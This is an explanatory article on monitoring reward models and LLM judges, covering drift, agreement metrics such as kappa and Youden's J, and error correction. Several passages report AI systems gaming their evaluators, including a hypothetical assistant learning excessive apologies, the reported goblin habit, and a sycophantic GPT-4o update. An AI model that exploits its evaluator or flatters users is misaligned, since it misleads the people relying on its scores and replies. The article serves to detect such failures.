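# Summary health measures for detecting degradation in reward models and LLM judges

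## What learned evaluators do and how they degrade

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or gives a verdict on another AI system's output. Developers need such models because much of what people want from a language model, such as a good reply to an angry customer, can't be tested mechanically the way code can. Human reviewers can judge these replies, but they are too slow and expensive to read millions of them. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats learned evaluators as a source of feedback separate from executable tests, with their own failure modes.

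Developers train a reward model on human preferences so that it can give any response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare responses. Either evaluator can go wrong while still returning numbers that look normal. A health measure is a number that a team computes repeatedly to check whether an evaluator is still reliable, and a composite measure combines several such numbers by a stated rule.

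### How a reward model learns from pairs

The raw material is a set of comparisons: a person reads one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons from 1952. That model assumes that each response i has a hidden strength p_i, and that a rater prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives

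P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model computes r. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, and adjust the weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons.

Suppose a customer asks why a replacement bank card has not arrived. Reply A looks up the parcel and gives a delivery date, while reply B apologises warmly and advises patience. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.70 and the update raises B's score relative to A's.

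The objective constrains only the differences between scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would therefore have given the same probabilities and losses as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Because a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own, a team that retrains its reward model cannot compare last month's average with this month's unless it first puts the two on a common scale. Liu and colleagues add that many reward models still generalise poorly to questions from other domains, or to reasoning in an unfamiliar format. This is a problem because a model in training keeps producing responses unlike those in the original comparisons.

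### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge works from instructions and needs no preference training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) represents it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the material the developer supplies with it (a rubric, a reference answer, worked examples) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can grade one response on an absolute scale (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging).

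Lambert reproduces a well-known pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and write a short explanation before printing a code for the first answer, the second, or a tie. It also instructs the judge not to favour an answer because of its position, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it. Researchers have since documented these biases, and instructing a judge to avoid them does not remove them.

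Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* offers a pointwise rubric for grading how a customer support agent handles a frustrated customer's refund request. The judge checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and kept to what the policy lookup returned, while ordinary code checks whether the refund went through. This split makes sense because this type of judge sees only text, and an agent can claim to have issued a refund that isn't in the database. This limitation is why You and colleagues devote their survey to newer judges that call tools and gather evidence before they decide.

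Judges are also not deterministic, so the same reply can earn a 7 on one run and a 6 on the next. Developers often reduce this variance by setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, but this does not make the grade more correct.

### Where the scores go

The most consequential use is training. OpenAI describes its own procedure in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025): the developers present the model with a prompt, rate its responses with a set of reward signals, and update it so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The model that developers train or select in this way is the policy. To track how far a policy has travelled, they use KL divergence, a measure of how far its output distribution has moved from its starting point:

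KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y from the current policy π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π₀ is the original model. It is zero when the two models are identical. If the original opened half its replies with an apology and the trained policy opens 90% of them that way, the divergence on that one choice is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The figure gives the size of the change and is silent on whether customers are better off for it.

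Developers also use scores to choose among responses. A system can generate several candidates and return only the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection), or developers can filter machine-written training data by score. Some teams use scores to compare whole models. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank releases a new version of a support agent to customers only if LLM judges score it at least as well as the current one on real or simulated conversations. Teams also use judges to monitor systems after release. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge scores each interaction, a dashboard plots the rolling mean, and an on-call team gets an alert when the mean falls.

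These uses differ in how strongly they exploit an evaluator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores over many updates and will find an error that produces them. Engineers who rewrite a prompt until the judge passes it at a release gate are running the same search by hand, more slowly.

### Drift, exploitation and loss of reliability

Suppose a bank has an LLM judge grade every reply from its support assistant on a scale of 1 to 10. The bank plots the weekly mean and uses the same grades to train the next version of the assistant.

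**Drift** is a change over time in how the evaluator scores the same items, or in the kind of items it receives. The bank rents its judge from an AI company. Over a weekend, the company replaces the underlying model, and replies that used to get a 7 now get a 6, although the assistant hasn't changed. According to Li, such changes can happen without notice, so a falling mean may reflect either a worse product or a different judge. If the team guesses wrong, it will either roll back a healthy product or accept a real regression. Newer judges are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that scores could shift in either direction when successive judge versions scored the same frozen items. Drift can also come from a change in traffic. When the bank starts to sell loans, the judge has to grade answers about repayment terms with a rubric written for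 lost cards.

**Exploitation**, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, occurs when the policy raises its score through the evaluator's errors rather than through better outputs. Suppose the bank's judge gives slightly too high a grade to replies that open with a long, warm apology. While the assistant apologises at a steady rate, the error inflates the mean grade by a constant amount and does limited harm. Once the bank trains the assistant on these grades, each apology earns reward, and after enough updates the assistant apologises at length even to customers who only ask for a branch's opening hours.

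OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a real case of this kind. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators compared training outputs with and without these creature words for the same tasks. One reward signal, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to responses without it. The investigation began with user complaints rather than a failing test. Users found the model oddly overfamiliar, which led the company to look into specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for those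 words to be included.

Lambert distinguishes this failure from ordinary overfitting in the same textbook's chapter on over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that exploits its evaluator earns higher scores even on new prompts, but higher scores no longer mean that its outputs are closer to what people wanted. Testing on new prompts with the same evaluator will therefore not expose the problem.

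**Loss of reliability** means that verdicts become noisier, more biased or less able to separate good outputs from bad. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own writing, and that they are sensitive to the wording of the rubric. The bank's judge might start to grade the same reply 5 on one run and 8 on the next, or give nearly everything a 7.

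Two rates describe how well an evaluator separates good from bad when its verdict is a yes or a no. If the bank's judge flags replies that failed the customer, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly failed replies that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, write the failure rate that a dashboard will show, on average, as

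observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

If a judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, and the true failure rate is 20%, the dashboard shows a failure rate of 24%. It still shows 24% if the judge decays to a TPR of 44% and an FPR of 19%. The decay becomes a problem when the product gets worse. If the true failure rate doubles to 40%, the dashboard shows 38% with the healthy judge but 29% with the decayed one, an increase of only 5 points when the true rate rose by 20.

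Something close to the extreme case happened at Meta, where Luo and Gao work. A panel of judges for business chat agents had been in production for more than a year when auditors first compared its live verdicts with independently reviewed human labels. The panel did no better than chance on failures caused by the agent itself. The metrics for its individual components had all looked acceptable, and the human reviewers who worked alongside it had been compensating for its errors.

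In practice, these failures overlap and can lead to one another. A fixed bias towards long answers makes a judge less reliable, and a model trained against that judge can learn to exploit the bias. A new judge version may be both harsher and noisier. The failures still need separate names because their remedies differ. Recalibrating the scale may be enough for a judge that has become uniformly stricter, but it won't correct an assistant that has learned to be sycophantic.

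### Why a rising mean score proves little

The proxy score is the score from the evaluator being checked, and the reference score is one from a more trusted source, such as human labels or a stronger judge. The proxy score on any reply equals the reference score plus an error, so the mean proxy score can rise because quality improved or because the error grew.

If the bank's mean grade rises from 7.0 to 7.6 over a quarter, there are at least three possible explanations. The assistant may have improved, with careful human graders scoring its replies 6.8 before and 7.4 after, and the judge 0.2 too generous throughout. The replies may instead have fallen from 6.8 to 6.6 by the same human standard, while the judge's excess generosity grew from 0.2 to 1.0 as the assistant learned what the judge overrates. Or the replies may have stayed at 6.8 while a new version of the judge graded more leniently.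 The mean grade follows the same path in all three cases, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish them, and some evidence has to come from outside the score.

Outside evidence helps check a proxy only to the extent that the two make different errors. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The live trial in effect measured user approval again, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that was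 too eager to please. How much the new signal contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI released several changes together and called its diagnosis an early assessment.

Nubank's reference is a survey that asks customers, just after they contact support, how likely they are to recommend the service. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between their offline scores and such outcomes, which is much better evidence than the judge's scores alone. They concede that a team can raise the survey result by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff, so they also track the share of problems that customers solve without a human.

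A cheaper outside check is the anchor set, a fixed set of items with frozen human labels that the judge rescores at intervals. Since the items and labels don't change, a sustained shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. But because the set is fixed, it can miss exploits that the assistant learns later. An anchor set from January contains none of the elaborate apologies that the assistant learned in March, so the judge can match the labels on every anchor while the assistant exploits it. Detecting this requires reference scores on fresh replies.

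### The parts of a health measure

Any health measure needs a signal, a baseline, an alarm threshold and an action to take when the signal crosses the threshold. A measure with more than one signal also needs a rule for combining them.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that vets short texts explaining why a service recommends an item. Each week human raters label about 300 of these texts, with extra weight on newer catalogue items, where drift is most likely. The team tracks how well the judge agrees with the raters. It bases the acceptable range on how much the raters disagree with one another, so the range widens in weeks when the sample is hard even for people. When a drift alarm goes off, the team retunes the judge on the enlarged set of labels. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and the old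 one stays available for rollback. Reading the texts each week has also revealed faults in the rubric that don't necessarily change the agreement figure.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests a much cruder threshold, with a formal review when humans override more than, say, 15% of a medical judge's verdicts. A fixed percentage is simple to apply but doesn't account for how difficult the cases are. The paper also notes that physicians often agree only moderately with one another, so a high override rate may reflect hard cases rather than a failing judge.

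A combining rule can produce a verdict instead of an average. Li runs one alarm on the live product and another on an anchor set, and uses the timing of the two alarms to reach a verdict of "none", "system" or "judge". Averaging the two signals would hide which one had moved, and the on-call team needs to know that to act.

When the threshold is breached, Meta investigates both the human raters and the judge, because either may be at fault. Luo and Gao also require a fresh estimate of the error rates after any change to the product, the traffic, the labelling guideline, the reference process, the judge's prompt or its underlying model. A product with frequent changes therefore needs frequent new estimates, each requiring new human labels.

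## Measuring a judge's agreement with human labels in one number

To plot a judge's agreement with human labels, a team first has to reduce it to a number. If the judge answers yes or no, comparing each verdict with the human label makes it a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, and the usual summary measures combine these four counts in different ways. The choice of measure matters because it can change which of two judges looks better, or whether a judge appears to have got worse.

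### Four counts, five numbers

For a judge that flags safety violations, true positives (TP) are the violations it flags, false negatives (FN) are the violations it misses, false positives (FP) are the acceptable replies it flags, and true negatives (TN) are the acceptable replies it passes. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two such judges on 1,000 labelled items, 83 of which are violations. The kappa values below follow from the judges' counts.

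| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (TP) | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed (FN) | 20 | 36 |
| Acceptable replies flagged (FP) | 133 | 69 |
| Acceptable replies passed (TN) | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

**Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that match the label, (TP + TN) / total. Judge B scores higher, at 89.5% to 84.7%. But a judge that never flagged anything would score higher than both, at 91.7%, because 91.7% of the replies in the set are acceptable.

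**F1** is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are violations, with recall, another name for the true positive rate (TPR). The formula omits true negatives, so F1 changes if the team treats "acceptable" as the positive class.

**Cohen's kappa** compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging:

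κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Judge A flags 19.6% of the items, and human labelers marked 8.3% as violations. Chance agreement is therefore 0.196 × 0.083 + 0.804 × 0.917, or about 0.754. Observed agreement is 0.847, so kappa is (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.38.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, which is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes. **Youden's J** is the TPR minus the false positive rate (FPR). Since J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, the two measures rank judges in the same order. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random or gives every item the same verdict. Each rate uses items from one class only, so neither measure depends on how common violations are in the labelled set.

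Judge A does better on these last two measures because catching 16 more of the 83 violations outweighs raising 64 more false alarms among the 917 acceptable replies.

### Why J scales the difference between two models

Collot and colleagues argue for J from what teams use judges for, which is mostly to compare how often different models misbehave. Let x be the true share of violations in a model's output and y the share that the judge flags. The earlier formula for the failure rate on a dashboard comes from adding the correct flags to the false alarms:

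y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x.

Now let the judge score two models whose true rates differ by Δx. The FPR term is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

Δy = J × Δx.

If one model's violation rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, judge A will show an average gap of 6.1 points and judge B 4.9. The decayed judge in the earlier bank example had a J of 0.25, so a 20-point rise in failures appeared as a rise of only 5 points.

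To test the argument, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges with random TPR and FPR and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose measured rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then used each metric to pick a judge by its score on a separate labelled set. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Judges chosen by balanced accuracy fell short of the best judge's ranking accuracy by 0.033 on average, about half the shortfall for judges chosen by accuracy (0.067).

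The size of that advantage depends on how the simulation was set up. TPR and FPR each took any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, so half of the simulated judges were worse than a coin toss. A real team usually chooses among judges that are all fairly good and much closer in quality. The paper's sample sizes also differ between the main text (200 replies per model and 800 labelled items) and the appendix (2,000 of each).

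A more basic gap in the argument is that J leaves out sampling noise. A rate y measured on n replies has a standard error of √(y(1 − y)/n), so a judge that flags more replies usually gives a noisier rate. The number of replies needed to detect a small difference between models is proportional to y(1 − y)/J². On the 1,000 items above, judge A's J is 25% higher than judge B's, but its standard error is also 24% higher, so it would need only about 2% fewer replies to detect the same difference. At a lower violation rate, judge B would need fewer replies.

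In a second case from the same paper, 20% of the items are violations. One judge catches 25% of them with an FPR of 2.5%, and the other catches 20% with no false alarms. The first judge has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.20. But the second would need about a quarter fewer replies to detect a small difference between models, so choosing by J arguably selects the wrong judge.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no verdicts and labels, does reflect this noise. Judges A and B have nearly equal coefficients, 0.427 and 0.423, and in the second case the judge without false alarms has the higher one, 0.41 versus 0.35. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) recommends it over both balanced accuracy and J for two-class problems in general. Its drawback for monitoring is that it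 changes when violations become more or less common, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the same equation for x gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

x = (y − FPR) / J.

Judge A flags 19.6% of the items, and (0.196 − 0.145) / 0.614 gives back the true rate of 8.3%. In practice the team estimates TPR and FPR on items with human labels and applies the correction to a much larger set that only the judge has scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, supply the missing error bars. With n judged replies, m₁ labelled violations and m₀ labelled acceptable replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

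[ y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J².

Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more replies. If a team estimated judge A's error rates from the 1,000 labelled items and then ran the judge on unlimited new replies, the corrected rate would still have a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. For judge B, the margin would be 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how many items of each class to label.

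The correction divides by J, so a low J makes it fragile. A low TPR can also mean that the judge flags nothing, which leaves nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production judge for transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one case reported no defects at all. If 5% of conversations are defective, a judge that catches one defect in five and never raises a false alarm has about a 60% chance of flagging nothing in a sample of 50, so a dashboard reading of zero from it is almost no evidence that the product is healthy.

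The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates on labelled items apply to the replies being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that it tolerates a change in the share of incorrect replies, provided that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether a reply is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the verdicts depended on which model wrote the reply. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Its J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

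Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model produced an interval that included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was better, running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled average for each model and uses the judge only to refine it, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

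Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also assumes stable error rates across models. That assumption is especially doubtful for a policy in training, which can learn exploits that the labelled set doesn't contain. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Separate estimates need more labels, which removes part of the saving that made the shared correction attractive.

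### What J misses

Suppose the bank's judge becomes stricter after an update. Its TPR rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and its FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.15. J stays at 0.80, so a chart of J would not show the change. But if 10% of replies truly fail, the measured failure rate rises from 18% (0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10) to 23% (0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10). A team that still corrected with the old error rates would report a true failure rate of 16.25%, even though the assistant had not changed.

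The measured rate equals the FPR plus J times the true rate. When the same version of a judge scores two models on the same day, the FPR cancels out of the difference between their measured rates. But a monitoring dashboard compares this month with last month, and if the judge was updated in between, any change in the FPR affects the comparison. A team that plots J should therefore plot the FPR next to it.

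Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, faced this choice when selecting a judge for a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Candidate judges decided whether answers met criteria that physicians had written, and Ren compared their verdicts with the physicians' verdicts on 6,853 examples. The last column is J, calculated from the two rates before it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Met criteria judged met | Unmet criteria judged unmet | J |
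|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.52 |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.50 |
| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.52 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a judge that always answers "met" beats three of the five real candidates. J shows that this judge is uninformative but can't separate gpt-oss-120b from gpt-5, which differ in how often they mark criteria as met. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and gpt-oss-120b came within 3.8 points of that figure, while gpt-5 fell nearly 19 points short. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly for this reason and partly because the project could host the model itself and rerun the scoring at no charge.

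### Kappa across 21 judges

Kappa remains the most common remedy for the weaknesses of raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both kappa and raw agreement for 21 language models from nine providers, using about 541,000 verdicts collected in March and April 2026. The verdicts cover three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred, with ties allowed. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

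| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 points |

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate. On MT-Bench, it exceeded kappa by at least 33.8 points for every judge. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. They put it at about one third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above any they observed. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their raw figure excludes comparisons that the human called a tie.

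On a set with two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half. Kappa then equals 2 × accuracy − 1, which is also J, and the gap between accuracy and kappa is the judge's error rate. Labels are roughly balanced on RewardBench, where the study randomised the order of the answers, and the gap is small there mainly because the judges make few errors. Kappa and J give the same value on a balanced labelled set, and the choice between them matters only when one label is rare.

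The judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven judges moved by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all of them. The rankings changed partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that tiny differences affect the order, and partly because agreeing with someone's taste in chat answers is a different skill from spotting a wrong proof. A judge's kappa on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about its kappa on a bank's support conversations.

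Norman and colleagues also tested for position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should then pick the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 percentage points, picking one position about 69% of the time, yet it was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test–retest coefficient of 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a coefficient of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, which rerunning the judges in the same order would only reproduce.

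Position bias can be worse on harder items. Reversing the order of the answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench items and 25.3% of JudgeBench items, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. A preference for longer answers had almost vanished in all 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict. The study used a single prompt template, so its results may not generalise to others.

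### Why kappa can fall to zero when nearly all labels agree

Kappa depends on how common each label is. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has a J of 0.80 however common failures are, but its kappa is 0.80 if half the items are failures, 0.59 if 10% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. On the Landis and Koch scale, which many papers use to describe kappa in words, these three values are "substantial", "moderate" and "slight". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary. Kappa's dependence on failure rates is a problem for a team watching for drift, because kappa can fall when the product improves and failures become rarer.

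The extreme case came up during the 21-judge study. The standard loader for RewardBench always puts the better answer first, so every human label is "A". A judge that answers "A" 90% of the time agrees with the labels 90% of the time, and chance agreement is also 90%. Kappa is therefore zero for any judge that makes at least one mistake. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a milder version among judges of coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that hardly ever occurred.

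*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as ticket-kiosk assistants and uses a judge to grade some aspects of their replies. A human annotator who never saw the judge's output rated 100 of the same items on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. The annotator and the judge gave the same score 69% of the time, but weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.02.

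The annotator gave the top score to 89 items and the judge to 73. If they had scored independently, both would have given the top score to about 65 items (0.89 × 0.73), and agreement on the lower scores would have added at most 3 more. Chance alone would therefore produce 65% to 68% agreement, and the observed agreement was 69%. Hendriks calls the low kappa an artefact of the skewed scores and offers Gwet's AC2, which was 0.81, as an alternative.

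AC2 is higher because it estimates chance agreement differently. In the unweighted version for two labels (AC1), chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters put in the first category. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this value can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. AC1 therefore stays high whenever both raters give most items the same score.

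That makes AC1 a poor detector of a judge that has stopped discriminating. Against an annotator who gives the top score to 89 items in 100, a judge that gave the top score to everything would get an AC1 of 0.88, but a kappa and a J of zero. The 0.81 mostly reflects how rare low scores were, while the 0.02 means that the sample contains almost no evidence that the judge and this annotator mark down the same items. The 0.02 doesn't prove that the judge is bad, since the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.18 and the annotator marked down only 11 items. The remedy is to label more low-scoring replies. On the two rubrics where Hendriks had a better mix of scores, kappa was 0.68 and 0.69.

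### When the human labels are themselves uncertain

Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it changes with prevalence and because it measures how consistently two raters label the same items, whereas someone choosing a judge wants to know how often the judge matches the truth. They argue that if the truth is known, there is no reason to correct for chance.

This is convincing when the label is a fact, such as whether a refund went through, but weaker when it is an opinion, such as whether a reply showed empathy. Suppose half the replies are good, and each human rater independently gets 10% of them wrong. Even a perfect judge would then have a J of only 0.80 against one rater's labels, and the team couldn't tell from J alone whether the errors were the judge's or the rater's. Two human raters would have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, while the judge would have a kappa of 0.80 with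 either of them. The judge therefore agrees with a typical rater better than a second rater would. Kappa allows this comparison because it treats both raters alike, whereas J requires the team to treat one rater's labels as correct.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) uses kappa to check a judge that decides whether a model has given up its position under pressure from a user. On 30 items that two people had both labelled, their kappa with each other was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. The judge's scores are unimpressive, but the similarly low human score suggests that the boundary between holding firm and giving in was unclear to the people as well as the judge, although 30 items is a small sample.

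A judge's agreement score should be compared with a human baseline measured in the same way. Researchers often score the judge against the median of several raters but use the agreement between individual raters as the baseline. This makes the judge look better, because a median is less noisy than any one person's rating. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters. On code readability, Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the median of nine raters, while agreement among the raters was only 0.23. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40. With this baseline, the judges that the original studies had rated best scored below humans in all nine overall comparisons, though the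 readability gap was not statistically significant.

Looking only at disputed items is also misleading. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat humans by 0.43 on code summaries whose content the raters disagreed about. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreements to define the disputed items. That rater also seemed to beat the other two, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters will look inconsistent, whoever they are compared with.

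Kappa doesn't correct for a badly posed question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks where raters must choose "yes" or "no" but may find both reasonable. People and models can resolve that forced choice differently even when they see the same ambiguity. In an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models, the judge chosen using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed for several acceptable answers. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, because a forced yes or no doesn't record whether they would also have accepted the other answer.

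## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts how a reward model performs in training

A reward model returns a score rather than a yes or no, so its agreement with people is usually measured by its accuracy on held-out pairs. A team keeps some human comparisons out of training and counts how often the model scores the preferred response higher. This is easy because preference data already comes in pairs, and checking the order of two responses doesn't require a scale of true quality. The alternative is to train a language model with each candidate reward model and compare the results, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes as prohibitively expensive. RewardBench, released in 2024, ranked reward models publicly by accuracy, and most later benchmarks followed it.

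*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) pointed out that accuracy measures how well a reward model has learned preferences, but the goal of training is a good policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

Using benchmark accuracy to predict how a reward model will perform in training assumes that the benchmark's responses resemble those the model will score in training, and that ranking responses correctly is enough. Benchmark responses mostly come from other language models (off-policy), while in training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses (on-policy).

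### Why a correct ranking can still teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attack the second assumption. Their argument starts from policy-gradient methods, the algorithms that most teams use to train a policy on a reward model's scores. Each update makes responses that scored above the policy's average more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest case, each response y has its own adjustable weight, which grows at the rate

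π(y) × [r(y) − average reward],

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r(y) its score. The size of the update depends on the distances between scores, and mainly on responses that the policy is likely to write. Accuracy ignores both. A pair counts as correct whether the better response wins by 0.01 or by 2, even if the policy would never write either.

Unlike accuracy, reward variance measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the current policy's responses to a prompt. It is the average squared distance between each response's score and the mean score. Suppose the bank's assistant can answer the question about the missing card in four ways, and two reward models score each answer from −1 to 1.

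| Reply | Probability | Wide model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the delivery date | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Apologises and advises patience | 50% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Tells the customer to call back | 30% | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| Unreadable text | almost 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both models order all six pairs correctly, so both are 100% accurate. Under this policy, the wide model's scores have a mean of 0.12 and a variance of 0.31. The flat model's scores have a mean of 0.945 and a variance of 0.0012, which is 256 times smaller. The weight on the best reply grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 with the wide model and 0.2 × 0.055 = 0.011 with the flat one, which is one sixteenth as fast.

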